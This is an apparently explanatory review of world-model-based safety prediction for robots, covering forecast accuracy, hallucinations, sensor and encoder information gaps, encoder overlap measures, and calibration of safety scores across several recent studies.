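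The forecaster is trained to minimise mean squared error, so when several futures are possible, its best forecast is their average, which can be safe even when some of those futures are not. Suppose a car has a 75% chance of ending up in the middle of the track and a 25% chance of ending up two metres to the side, and the track extends one metre each way from the middle. The average position is half a metre from the middle, which is safe, even though the car has a 25% chance of leaving the track. A world model that samples many separate futures avoids this problem because the predictor can count how many of them are safe.

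The evaluator classifies the forecast. In 2023 it worked on decoded images, which were often blurred or had inverted colours. Mao and colleagues trained one evaluator on images with random brightness changes, inversion and blur. For the racing car, they also wrote a simple rule. The car always appears at the same place in the image, so the rule averages the pixels around it to tell track from grass. It detects inverted colours from the median brightness of the whole image. They reported that evaluators working directly on latent states did particularly badly. In 2025, however, latent evaluators did about as well as image evaluators on ordinary data and missed fewer hazards on distorted forecasts.

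### Accuracy on three robots

The three robots are the racing car, the Donkey Car and the cart pole, which is safe while its pole is within 6 degrees of vertical. The main measure is the F1 score. If S is the number of safe cases called safe, M the number of missed hazards and A the number of false alarms, then

F1 = 2S / (2S + M + A).

Hazards that the predictor detects correctly do not appear in this formula. If 95% of the test cases are safe, a predictor that always answers "safe" has an F1 score of 97%. The missed-hazard rate, which is the share of unsafe cases called safe, would be 100%. (The papers list it as the "false positive rate", because they count "safe" as the positive answer.)

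The table gives results from the 2025 study at the shortest and longest horizons it lists. Each cell shows the F1 score followed by the missed-hazard rate, both in percent.

| Predictor | Racing car, 60 steps | Racing car, 180 steps | Cart pole, 10 steps | Cart pole, 30 steps | Donkey Car, 30 steps | Donkey Car, 90 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic CNN | 88.0 / 27.3 | 73.8 / 54.1 | 99.7 / 8.4 | 95.2 / 34.4 | 89.0 / 26.4 | 77.2 / 42.8 |
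| Monolithic LSTM | 87.9 / 26.6 | 75.0 / 44.6 | 98.3 / 5.3 | 85.7 / 36.4 | 84.7 / 24.9 | 69.9 / 38.7 |
| Composite LSTM | 86.0 / 16.8 | 73.6 / 35.4 | 99.7 / 10.4 | 87.5 / 39.5 | 85.9 / 32.6 | 76.2 / 36.7 |
| Monolithic Transformer | 87.3 / 25.5 | 74.6 / 42.8 | 98.4 / 13.9 | 87.2 / 37.3 | 89.0 / 25.8 | 73.3 / 40.3 |
| Composite Transformer | 83.8 / 17.1 | 70.2 / 35.7 | 99.5 / 14.5 | 95.2 / 31.3 | 84.5 / 41.1 | 74.6 / 47.9 |
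| Composite VQ-Transformer | 94.6 / 18.2 | 79.0 / 35.7 | 98.7 / 3.6 | 88.2 / 28.3 | 88.2 / 32.1 | 77.2 / 41.9 |

The best F1 score on the racing car falls from 94.55% at 60 steps to 79.03% at 180, where the predictor classifies 36% of the unsafe cases as safe. At the longest horizon, every predictor on all three robots misses at least 28% of the hazards. A warning system could lower the miss rate by requiring a higher score before it classifies a case as safe, but this would cause more false alarms.

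### Is forecasting first really better?

Mao and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that composite predictors outperform monolithic ones and that monolithic ones lose accuracy faster as the horizon grows. On the racing car, the composite VQ-Transformer has the best F1 score at all three horizons, but the composite LSTM scores lower than the monolithic LSTM at each of them, by almost seven points at 120 steps. The VQ-Transformer also loses 15.5 points between 60 and 180 steps, more than the monolithic predictors, which lose between 11.8 and 14.2.

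The results for the other robots are mixed. On the cart pole, the composite LSTM beats the monolithic one at every horizon, but the VQ-Transformer does worse than the plain composite Transformer at all three. On the Donkey Car, the CNN matches or beats every composite predictor in F1, even though it receives only one image. Its F1 scores at 60 and 90 steps are identical to the VQ-Transformer's to two decimals, while their missed-hazard rates differ. This could be a copying error. The table does not include the spread between training runs. In the 2023 study, scores for the racing car at long horizons typically varied by several points between controllers and resampled data, so gaps of one or two points mean little.

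On the racing car, composite predictors have a clearer advantage in missed hazards. At 180 steps they miss 34% to 36% of hazards, while monolithic predictors miss 43% to 54%. The composite LSTM misses fewer hazards than the monolithic LSTM but has a lower F1 score, so it must raise more false alarms, which many engineers would accept. The paper also reports lower missed-hazard rates for composite predictors on the Donkey Car, but in its table every composite predictor misses more hazards than every monolithic one at 30 steps.

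The 2023 results help to explain the reversal. The monolithic LSTM's F1 score on the racing car at 180 steps barely changed, from 74.9% in 2023 to 74.95% in 2025. The composite LSTM's score rose to 74%, from 38% with the learned evaluator or 64% with the pixel rule. The two test sets may not be comparable, because the 2023 study balanced its test data too. Still, the composite predictors' gain appears to come from better forecasting and classification methods.

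In 2023, the results depended heavily on which evaluator classified the forecasts, even though the forecasts came from the same type of network. At 200 steps, the learned evaluator missed only 18% of the hazards, but its F1 score of 36% means that it also rejected most of the safe cases. The pixel rule had an F1 score of 60% but missed 88% of the hazards. The forecasts contained so little usable information at that horizon that the learned evaluator labeled most of them unsafe, while the pixel rule labeled most of them safe.

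Later measurements confirm that forecasts are much harder to classify than photographs. In 2025, Mao and colleagues hand-labeled 500 badly distorted forecasts for each robot. For the racing car, the image evaluator's F1 score fell from 99.6% on normal images to 63.9% on these forecasts, and its missed-hazard rate rose from 0.4% to 52.8%. Adapting the evaluator to each new image recovers part of the lost performance.

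Monolithic predictors are also easy to share between controllers. In 2023, Mao and colleagues trained some predictors on runs of a single controller, and others on a mixture of controllers with the actions as an extra input. The monolithic LSTM's F1 score was 80.9% for a single controller and 80.8% for the mixture at 100 steps, and 72.3% and 69.7% at 200 steps. An engineer who expects to retrain the controller often may find a shareable predictor more useful than a few points of accuracy.

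The group has since used the two components separately. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) predict the safety of a physical Donkey Car from a single image. They use a world model only to measure how unusual the current images and motion are.

### How imagined futures go wrong

World models can produce sharp, plausible images of events that would not happen. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied such errors in a 350-million-parameter model. They trained it on 200 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking robots and arcade games, and held out ten more as new environments. Their full dataset has 427 hours of video, with the action recorded at every frame.

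They distinguish three kinds of hallucination by the stage at which the error arises. In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder misrepresent the current image. For example, given an unfamiliar maze, the model may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data. Better forecasting cannot fix this because the forecast starts from the wrong scene.

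In action-marginalised hallucination, the forecast hardly depends on the actions. Hansen and Wang detect it by shuffling the actions between examples and measuring how much the prediction error grows. If it grows by less than 10%, they treat the forecast as independent of the actions. Scene-diverging hallucination occurs when the model predicts something physically impossible during the rollout. In the game Pong, for instance, a ball that has just scored may jump back into play.

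Each kind could hide a hazard from a safety predictor. A race car's world model might replace an unfamiliar sharp bend with a gentle one from the training track. It might show the car following the bend when the controller steers the wrong way, or put the car back on the track after it has left. Wang and colleagues warn that realistic images can conceal errors in physics and in cause and effect.

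Hansen and Wang trace all three kinds of hallucination to situations that are rare in the training data. Their maps of several tasks show hallucinations concentrated near the edges of the region the robot visited. This is a problem for safety prediction, because a robot with a competent controller rarely visits states close to failure. The shortage of failures therefore affects the forecaster as well as the evaluator, and unlabeled driving data helps only if it includes states close to failure.

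They also tested three warning signals that need no labels or extra training. One decodes a predicted latent state ẑ into an image, encodes that image again and measures the difference:

u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖.

A forecast unlike anything in the training data tends to change on this round trip. A second signal measures how much the prediction still changes during the last steps of its computation. The third measures how much predictions disagree when repeated with different random noise. Fast scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical amount of motion.

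On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 in magnitude with rollout quality. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a hallucinating case gets a higher score than a sound one, was 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for diverging scenes. For diverging scenes, however, the amount of motion alone reached 0.93. These scores are also aggregated by task, so they are better evidence of which tasks the model handles badly than of when a particular rollout goes wrong, which is what a monitor has to detect.

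More suitable data reduced the errors. Sampling every task equally often, instead of every frame, slightly improved every forecasting measure. For the ten unfamiliar tasks, Hansen and Wang collected 50 new trajectories per task, choosing actions for which the model's own signal predicted hallucination. Before this, the model's forecasts were much worse than repeating the last image, and afterwards they were better. When the model planned the robot's actions, its score rose from 0.276 to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. Data from expert controllers or human players gave a score of 0.362.

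Training on recordings in which the robot did nothing also made the images far more accurate, but the planning score fell to 0.163. Each task had only three test episodes, so small differences in these scores are uncertain, but this drop is clear evidence against judging a world model by the accuracy of its images. All the experiments took place in simulation, without the sensor noise of a real robot.

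*MEND* (2026) corrects hallucinations during the rollout. Its latent state is a grid in which each cell describes one patch of the image. The method finds suspicious cells and moves them towards values typical of valid states, leaving the others fixed. This suits errors that start in one place, which is how the paper describes hallucinations. In safety prediction, however, a correction could turn a real accident into an ordinary scene, because accidents also look unusual. Mao and colleagues (2026) chose not to repair camera images for a similar reason, since a repair might add structure that was never there.

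### Forecasting positions instead of pictures

If a forecast consists of positions and angles, a program can check the safety rule directly. It needs no evaluator and no safety labels.

*Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) builds such a predictor from pretrained models without further training. The Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network, outlines the objects in each image, and a program computes their centres. A language model, either GPT-3.5 or Gemma 7B, receives the past centres and actions as text and returns the next centres as a list of numbers. The program then moves the objects' pixels to match, producing a new image for the controller, and the cycle repeats.

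The tests used a cart pole, which is safe while its pole is less than 45 degrees from vertical, and a lunar lander, which must stay above its landing zone. In these tests, a case counts as safe only if every step in the window is safe. On the lander, GPT-3.5 with eight past frames missed fewer than 1% of hazards at every horizon from 10 to 60 steps. Its F1 score was 97% at 20 steps but only 33% at 50 steps, so at 50 steps it mostly raised false alarms.

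In cart pole tests that started with the pole upright, the same model missed 25% of the hazards at 10 steps and all of them at 30. Its F1 score at 30 steps was still 96.5%, because nearly all the cases were safe. A small network trained on 30,000 sequences of object positions missed 14% and had an F1 score of 99.7%.

The paper describes the pretrained predictor as comparable to supervised learning, but it was clearly worse on the cart pole. The comparison is hardly meaningful on the lander, because the trained networks never recognised a safe case and so had F1 scores of zero. A standard world model classified every lander case as safe. Both language models are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of what a current one could do.

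Another way to obtain meaningful latent states is to train for them. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, assume that the engineer knows the form of the equations of motion but not constants such as mass or friction. For the Donkey Car they use a bicycle model, a standard simplification of how a car steers. The forecaster computes

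ẑₜ₊₂ = φ(zₜ, zₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁; θ),

where φ is now the equation of motion, z holds the physical quantities read from the images, a is the action and θ contains the unknown constants. The two consecutive states provide the speed. Training adjusts θ until the forecasts fit the data.

For each image, the method uses samples from a range roughly centred on the true state, such as a rough position from GPS, so it does not need exact measurements. If the possible positions span ten metres and the range covers 10% of them, the range is one metre wide and its centre may be up to half a metre off. In the experiments, a program created these ranges by shifting the true values at random. Random shifts average out over many images, whereas a badly calibrated sensor could be wrong in the same direction every time.

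The researchers collected 60,000 trajectories for each of three systems: a cart pole, a lunar lander and the Donkey Car. Over 30 steps, the physical models predicted the state more accurately than an LSTM or a Transformer, whose errors grew quickly. The most stable version first compressed the image with a codebook, then extracted the physical quantities in a separate stage. The study measured errors in the predicted state, not missed hazards, so it does not show how often a safety check based on these forecasts would be right.

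Known equations also help only with the quantities they include. A bicycle model can predict how a car slides wide in a bend, but not that a shelf beside the track is about to fall. To predict such events, *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) combines equations with a pretrained vision-language model. The vision-language model predicts from the image what will happen and when, such as a fixture coming loose. An explicit motion model then computes where the object will go, and the robot checks whether its backup manoeuvre would still be safe.

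In simulations of a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with falling fixtures, collapsing supports and objects knocking into each other, the method using a vision-language model's predictions kept 99.3% of runs safe. A method that used only the obstacles' current positions kept 43.3% safe. That baseline could not anticipate falls, so the comparison shows how much such predictions help, but not whether a vision-language model makes them better than a forecaster trained for the task.

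## Checking that the sensors and the learned state reveal the danger

A predictor can use only what the sensors measure and the encoder keeps. A colour camera does not measure temperature, so a pan can overheat with little change in the image. A camera pointed at an opaque bottle shows a spill only once the contents are falling. The encoder can also discard an obstacle that is clearly visible in the image, leaving no information about it in the latent state.

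In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) call the pan example an estimation gap, because the observations do not determine whether the robot is safe now. They call the bottle example a prediction gap, because the failure can be recognised when it happens but not predicted from the earlier images. They built a cooking experiment for each gap, using a Franka Research 3 robot arm.

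### Melting wax with a colour camera

In the first experiment, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and any temperature above 72 °C counted as unsafe. Cameras on the wrist recorded colour and thermal images. The researchers collected 180 runs in which a person moved the pan up and down by remote control, and a program used the thermal images to label the frames. They trained one world model on colour images alone and another on both kinds, and trained a safety filter inside each. The filter learns when to take over from the robot's own controller and which fallback action to use. That controller left the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter could prevent overheating.

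The filter that used thermal images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20. The colour-only filter did intervene, and at a lower temperature on average than the thermal filter, but the fallback action it had learned usually left the pan where it was. In one recorded lift that Kim and colleagues examined, the colour-only world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. Training on such predictions does not teach a filter to lift the pan rather than wait.

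They then trained a third world model that received only colour images but learned to reconstruct both colour and thermal images. The thermal images served only as training targets, so the robot needs no thermal camera in use. The filter using this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but too early and at widely varying temperatures. On the thermal image's brightness scale, where 0.75 marks the limit, it took over at 0.52 on average, compared with 0.70 for the filter that received thermal images, and the spread was almost three times as large. The extra training taught the model that lifting cools the wax, but could not give it the current temperature.

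The lift rate is a lenient measure, because a program that lifted the pan immediately in every trial would also score 100%. Kim and colleagues also report the best-performing checkpoint of each learned filter rather than the last one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that thermal training targets can produce a sensible fallback action, but not that a colour camera can reliably time that action.

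In a simulation from the same paper, a vehicle starts inside a hot area and must leave before it overheats. Colour images show the burn damage only after the vehicle has left. A filter trained on these images kept the vehicle inside, where it overheated. The classifier could not detect damage there, so staying received a better safety score than leaving. With thermal images, the filter drove the vehicle out in time. A safety filter trained on incomplete observations can thus learn to avoid states where damage is visible, even when avoiding them causes the failure.

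### Pouring from an opaque bottle

In the second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. A run counted as a failure if more than five grains visibly spilled. The robot had a colour camera on its wrist and, on one finger, a touch sensor that could register the weight of the rice. The training data were 650 runs, half with an empty bottle. The controller produced chunks of 16 actions, and the world model predicted the highest spill probability over each chunk before the robot carried it out.

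Kim and colleagues let the robot pour from a full bottle 50 times without intervening. The colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the chunks that caused a spill. With touch sensing, this happened only once.

Missing information alone does not fully explain such low scores. Suppose a certain tilt always spills from a full bottle and never from an empty one. If half the bottles are full, the correct probability without touch is 50%. The colour-only model's scores were below 20%, so it was probably also badly calibrated, or unable to tell when during the tilt the rice would start to fall.

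The researchers next adjusted each model's alarm threshold, using conformal prediction on the 50 recorded spills, so that the filter would let through about 12% of spilling chunks. The resulting threshold was a predicted probability of 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. They then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one. The table gives the share of runs in which the filter let the robot pour.

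| Sensors | Full bottle (missed hazard) | Empty bottle (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration brought both filters close to the target for missed hazards, but the colour-only filter did so by refusing most pours. It allowed 14% of the dangerous pours and 18% of the harmless ones, a difference of two runs out of 50. Allowing one pour in seven at random, without using the camera, would have worked about as well. Calibration can limit how often a predictor misses a hazard, but it cannot add the information needed to tell a full bottle from an empty one.

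### Measuring what an observation reveals

Kim and colleagues propose two tests that an engineer can run on recorded data before deploying a filter. One measures the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y,

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, or the uncertainty about it before seeing the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing their difference by H(Y) gives a score from 0, if the observation contains no information about safety, to 1, if it fully determines the label.

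Nobody can compute H(Y | X) directly for images, so the test estimates a bound. The engineer freezes the world model's encoder and trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the encoder's output. The probe's average log loss on new data is at least as large as H(Y | X), so H(Y) minus this loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. For example, if 15% of frames are unsafe, H(Y) is 0.61 bits, and a probe with an average loss of 0.475 bits scores (0.61 − 0.475)/0.61, or about 0.22.

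For the wax, the score was 0.221 with colour images and 0.801 with thermal images. Because most frames are safe, plain accuracy made the colour camera look much better, at 87% against 97% for the thermal camera. The model that learned to reconstruct thermal images from colour input scored only 0.15. This is consistent with its behaviour, as it lifted the pan reliably but at the wrong time.

A score may be low because the sensor didn't measure the information, the encoder dropped it, or a linear probe is too simple to find it. An engineer can narrow down the cause by training a larger network on the raw images and labels. The wax scores also rest on little data. Kim and colleagues used 80% of their 40 runs to train the probe, 10% to calibrate it, and the remaining four runs to test it.

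For the rice, the colour camera alone scored 0.962, almost as high as the camera and touch sensor together. The score is high because the label records whether rice is spilling now, and a spill in progress is easy to see. Finding a gap in prediction requires testing whether the sensor data can predict later spills.

### Testing the forecast

The other test runs the world model open-loop, meaning it receives no new images. The engineer gives the model three frames from a held-out run and the actions the robot then took, lets it predict 16 steps, and compares the predicted safety labels with the recorded ones.

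This separated the models well on the wax task. The colour-only model had an F1 score of 89.9%, and 14.9% of all its forecasts were false alarms. With thermal images, the F1 score was 98.6% and false alarms fell to 0.4% of forecasts. The model trained to reconstruct thermal images from colour input had an F1 score of 94.3%, so it had learned more about the effects of actions even though its probe score had not improved.

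On the rice task, the F1 scores were 98.8% without touch and 99.1% with it, but the colour-only model later gave low probabilities to most of the spilling chunks. An engineer who looked only at the F1 scores would have missed the need for the touch sensor. The scores are probably close because many of the recorded windows are easy. The camera is sufficient if rice is already falling in the first three frames or if the robot barely tilts the bottle.

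Kim and colleagues therefore also looked at the windows on which the two models disagreed. The model with touch was right in about 75% of these, and the colour-only model in 25%. Another way to show the difference between the models would be to test only windows that start before any sign of failure and contain a motion that could cause a failure.

### Why encoders drop small hazards

An encoder can discard a hazard that the camera recorded if keeping it does little to reduce the training error. Many world models learn by reconstructing images, with the error summed over all pixels. An obstacle measuring 3 × 3 pixels makes up 0.2% of a 64 × 64 image, so leaving it out adds less error than getting the texture of the floor slightly wrong. *Dreaming* (2020), a paper on learning world models without reconstruction, calls this effect object vanishing.

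*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for testing whether world models capture small but important objects. It uses five standard simulated control tasks with the important objects shrunk, for example a ball to one twelfth of its usual size and a pole to one twentieth of its usual width. The paper's own world model learns latent states that match the features of the current image, while keeping those features from duplicating one another, instead of reconstructing the image. It clearly outperformed the established methods on these tasks, but adding random image shifts, a common training technique, made it significantly worse. The benchmark measures task performance rather than safety, but a hazard could also be only a few pixels wide.

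An encoder trained without reconstruction can still lose the information that matters. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* proves that a model trained to predict its own next latent state can reach the lowest possible loss while its encoder drops every unstable part of the motion. If a stable part of the state develops independently of the rest, the encoder can keep only that part and the model can still predict the next latent state perfectly. This encoder also satisfies the usual safeguard against trivial solutions, which requires latent states to vary, because the stable part varies.

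The paper's remedy trains the model to recover the robot's actions from the latent states before and after them. This forces the encoder to keep everything the actions can influence, which does not include a box the robot has not touched yet. Wang and colleagues distinguish more generally between a latent state that is sufficient for the task and one that is sufficient for safety. Two situations can have the same expected reward but differ in a detail that determines which action is safe.

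### Fibers and overlap

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) developed a way to measure how information lost in encoding affects a safety filter. They use the term "fiber" for the set of all states that an encoder maps to the same latent state. A filter that receives only the latent state and a proposed action must give the same answer for that action in every state on a fiber. If the action is safe in one of these states and unsafe in another, the filter is wrong in at least one of them. No classifier or monitor that uses only the same latent state and action can correct this.

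In recorded data, no two latent states are exactly equal, so the method groups similar ones. It divides the latent states into clusters and the actions into bins, and each pairing of a cluster with a bin is a cell. The overlap is the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Suppose the data contain 100 safe actions, spread over three cells. The first cell holds 60 safe actions and no unsafe ones, the second holds 30 safe and 2 unsafe, and the third holds 10 safe and 8 unsafe. The overlap is (30 + 10)/100 = 40%.

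For a filter that makes one decision per cell, the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that it must refuse in order to accept no unsafe action in the data. The proof is short. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe and bⱼ unsafe actions. To accept no unsafe action, the filter has to refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1, and it then refuses all the safe actions in those cells as well. Their share is

overlap = ( Σ aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1 ) / ( Σ aⱼ over all cells ).

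A filter that refuses exactly these cells and no others reaches this minimum.

A trained classifier can draw finer distinctions than one decision per cell, so the overlap does not limit every filter. The overlap also depends on cell size, since larger cells are more likely to contain at least one unsafe action. It is useful for comparing encoders on the same data at the same resolution, and measuring it requires only labeled actions, not the true state.

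### A block that the planner's encoder dropped

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three encoders in a simulated maze, where a ball rolls through a U-shaped corridor with a block at a random position. The encoders receive two 64 × 64 pixel camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images show the block. Each action is five pushes, and if the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows. The data come from 3,000 runs with random actions, of which 16.8% were unsafe.

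The planner's encoder is part of the world model that the robot uses to plan its path. The researchers trained it without safety labels, using the action-recovery method described above. The jointly trained encoder has the same design, but it is also trained to predict the safety labels. The safety encoder is a separate, smaller network trained only on safety information, and it leaves the planner's world model unchanged. Its latent state has 20 numbers, while the other two have 192 each. The researchers trained the same kind of small classifier on each latent state and calibrated all three classifiers to miss 2% of hazards.

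| Measure | Planner's encoder | Jointly trained encoder | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Hazards missed | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards missed, block only | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The filter on the planner's encoder met its target, missing 1.8% of all hazards, but it missed 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. The ball's position and velocity are enough to predict many collisions with walls, and good results on those collisions offset the misses on the block in the overall rate. Someone who checked only that rate would have approved a filter that did not reliably detect the block.

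A further test, on 600 pairs of scenes, confirmed that the block was missing from the latent state. The scenes in each pair differed only in where the block stood, which made the same action unsafe in one scene and safe in the other. The planner's encoder typically placed the two latent states of a pair about 80,000 times closer together than those of unrelated scenes. The filter on this encoder gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter on the separate safety encoder answered correctly for both scenes in 86% of the pairs.

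Adding the safety labels to the world model's training barely helped, and the filter using the jointly trained encoder distinguished only 10% of the pairs. The experiment does not establish why, because the researchers tried only one weight for the safety loss, and a larger one might have made a difference. The safety encoder is also a convolutional network instead of a transformer, so the separate training may not account for the whole improvement.

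Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all runs ended in a collision with a wall and 11% in a collision with the block. With the safety encoder, the filter kept the goal rate at 72% and reduced wall collisions to 6% and block collisions to 1%. With the planner's own encoder, the filter stopped the ball so often that it reached only 39% of the goals, and 3% of runs still ended in a collision with the block.

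The overlap was only one influence on how many safe actions the filters refused. The same kind of classifier refused 26% of safe actions when given the true positions of the ball and the block, compared with 16% when given the safety encoder's latent state. The true positions contain all the relevant information, so the difference must come from how easily a small classifier can learn from each input. The ranking also depended on the permitted miss rate. At 20%, all three filters refused about 4% of safe actions.

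These results come from one simulated maze and one world model. The researchers trained the planner's encoder and the jointly trained encoder only once each, and the 2% target applies to random actions like those in the recorded data, not to the actions a planner chooses. The 15.3% figure is still a strong reason to be wary of overall error rates, whichever encoder works best for other robots.

### Hidden quantities that keep growing

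The harm that a quantity dropped by the encoder can do depends on how it changes over time. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a cart balancing a pole on a track that extends two metres each way. Suppose the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. The pole's motion does not depend on where the cart is, so the world model can predict the latent states perfectly. In one run the cart starts at rest in the middle, and in another it starts 1.5 metres to the side, moving outwards at 0.5 m/s. The latent states and actions are identical in both runs, but one cart leaves the track after 9 seconds and the other after 1.8 seconds, at opposite ends.

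A monitor that receives only the latent states and actions cannot tell these runs apart, even with a longer memory, because their histories are the same. The world model's prediction error is zero, so checking it does not help either. The paper proves that no safety guarantee can exist if some quantity grows without limit, safety keeps falling as it grows, and the latent state never reflects it.

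If the hidden quantity stays within bounds, the latent state can still give a lower bound on the safety margin. The paper defines the fiber defect as how far the true safety margin can fall below that of a chosen reference state with the same latent state. If the reference state's margin is 50 cm and the defect is 20 cm, the robot's margin is at least 30 cm, minus a deduction for the world model's error. Memory also helps if the hidden quantity, like the race car's tyre wear, affects the sensor readings over time. The weaker this effect is, the more sensor noise distorts the estimate of the hidden quantity.

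To see whether training can reduce the defect, the researchers trained 30 pairs of encoders for the cart and pole. The encoders in each pair differed only in whether training also required the cart's position to be readable from the latent state. This requirement reduced the typical position error from 13.9 cm to 0.6 cm. It also reduced the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03, on a safety scale that runs from 1 in the middle of the track to 0 at its ends. The world model's prediction error did not reflect the improvement and was slightly larger on average. These encoders received the true state as input, which makes the task much easier than learning from images. The defect estimates come from samples, so they do not prove that any of the encoders is safe.

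### Choosing and testing an encoder

Many robots use an encoder that others have trained on millions of general images. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five such encoders, and one trained together with the world model, as the basis for safety filters in simulation. Training the encoder further on the safety task reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. In the best case, a car steering around two obstacles, the average fell from 4.96 violations per run to 0.60.

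In a harder navigation task, this extra training made most of the filters so cautious that the robot reached fewer goals. It also changed the latent states, so the existing world model no longer worked with them and would have needed retraining. A separate safety encoder avoids this problem. Tabbara and colleagues also found that even when a classifier recognised failures well from an encoder's output, the encoder did not always produce a good filter, so a high probe score is necessary but not sufficient.

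An engineer can combine these tests for each hazard, and can start by recording runs that contain it and training both a linear probe on the latent state and a larger network on the raw sensor data. If only the larger network recognises the hazard, the encoder is probably dropping it, and a separate safety encoder is the most promising remedy. If neither does, the sensor probably does not show the hazard, in which case the robot needs another sensor, such as a thermal camera for the pan. If the extra sensor is too expensive to install on every robot, the engineer can mount it on one and use its data as training targets, but the wax experiment suggests that interventions will then be poorly timed.

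If the probe succeeds, the engineer next runs the world model forward from moments before the hazard becomes visible and compares its forecasts with what happened. Forecasts that fail only in these cases suggest a prediction gap. A sensor that measures the cause in advance can close the gap, as the touch sensor partly did for the bottle. Without such a sensor, the engineer can still calibrate the alarm threshold to limit missed hazards, but this causes many more false alarms.

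A useful final check is to compare predictions for pairs of scenes that differ in only one hazard, which does not require a simulator. For the race car, someone could photograph the track from the same spot with and without a box in the lane. If the predicted chance of staying safe hardly changes between the two images, the predictor cannot detect the box, even if its overall error rate is on target.

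## Turning scores into probabilities and alarms with known error rates

Most safety predictors output a score between 0 and 1. The score may be higher for safer situations and still be wrong as a probability. If the robot stops whenever its predicted chance of staying safe falls below 95%, that prediction has to match how often the robot stays safe. If the score only triggers an alarm, the engineer needs to know how many hazards the alarm misses and how often it goes off when there is no hazard. Engineers can address both problems after training, using labeled cases that were not used in training.

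### Measuring calibration

Suppose a predictor gives the race car a safety chance of 90% in 100 test cases and 60% in another 100. The car stays safe in 80 of the 90% cases and in 60 of the 60% cases. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups the cases into bins by predicted chance and averages the gap between prediction and outcome, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (nⱼ/n) · |sⱼ − qⱼ|.

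Bin j holds nⱼ of the n cases, sⱼ is the fraction of them that turned out safe, and qⱼ is their average predicted chance of being safe. In the example, the ECE is ½ · |0.80 − 0.90| + ½ · |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If 70 of the 60% cases had been safe, a single bin with all 200 cases would have an average prediction of 75% and a safe fraction of 75%. The ECE would be zero, even though the predictions were ten points too high in half the cases and ten points too low in the other half.

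The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the car was safe and 0 if it was not:

(80 · 0.1² + 20 · 0.9² + 60 · 0.4² + 40 · 0.6²) / 200 = 0.205.

The table compares this predictor with two others on the same 200 cases, 140 of which were safe.

| Predictor | Output | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% or 60% | 0.05 | 0.205 |
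| Corrected | 80% or 60% | 0 | 0.200 |
| Constant | always 70% | 0 | 0.210 |

An engineer who chose a predictor by ECE alone could end up with the constant one, which gives no warning. The constant predictor has the worst Brier score, because that score also rewards giving different probabilities to cases that turn out differently. A predictor that was certain and always right would score 0, so even the corrected one separates these cases only weakly.

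### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling corrects all scores with a single number T. It converts a score q to log-odds, z = ln(q/(1 − q)), divides by T and converts back:

q′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

The engineer picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out cases. Values above 1 pull all scores towards 50%, and values below 1 push them away from it. Fitting one number takes little data, but one number cannot correct every kind of error. In the example, T = 1.58 correctly turns the 90% predictions into 80%, but it also turns the 60% predictions, which were already right, into 56%.

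Temperature scaling also leaves a score of 50% unchanged, which is a problem for predictors trained on artificially balanced data. Suppose 95% of real cases are safe but half of the training cases were unsafe. A score of 50% then means the images are equally likely in safe and unsafe cases, so the correct probability of safety is 95%, and the correction has to multiply the odds by 19. Logistic calibration can do this because it adds a constant to the log-odds as well as rescaling them.

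Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function that comes closest to the held-out outcomes in squared error, without assuming a formula for the correction. The algorithm sorts the cases by score and merges neighboring groups whenever the higher-scoring group has a lower safe fraction. For example, three groups of equal size with scores of 50%, 60% and 70% might turn out safe in 55%, 70% and 60% of cases. The algorithm merges the upper two groups and assigns both 65%. This method could correct the 90% predictions and leave the 60% predictions alone, but with few cases it also fits steps to chance variation.

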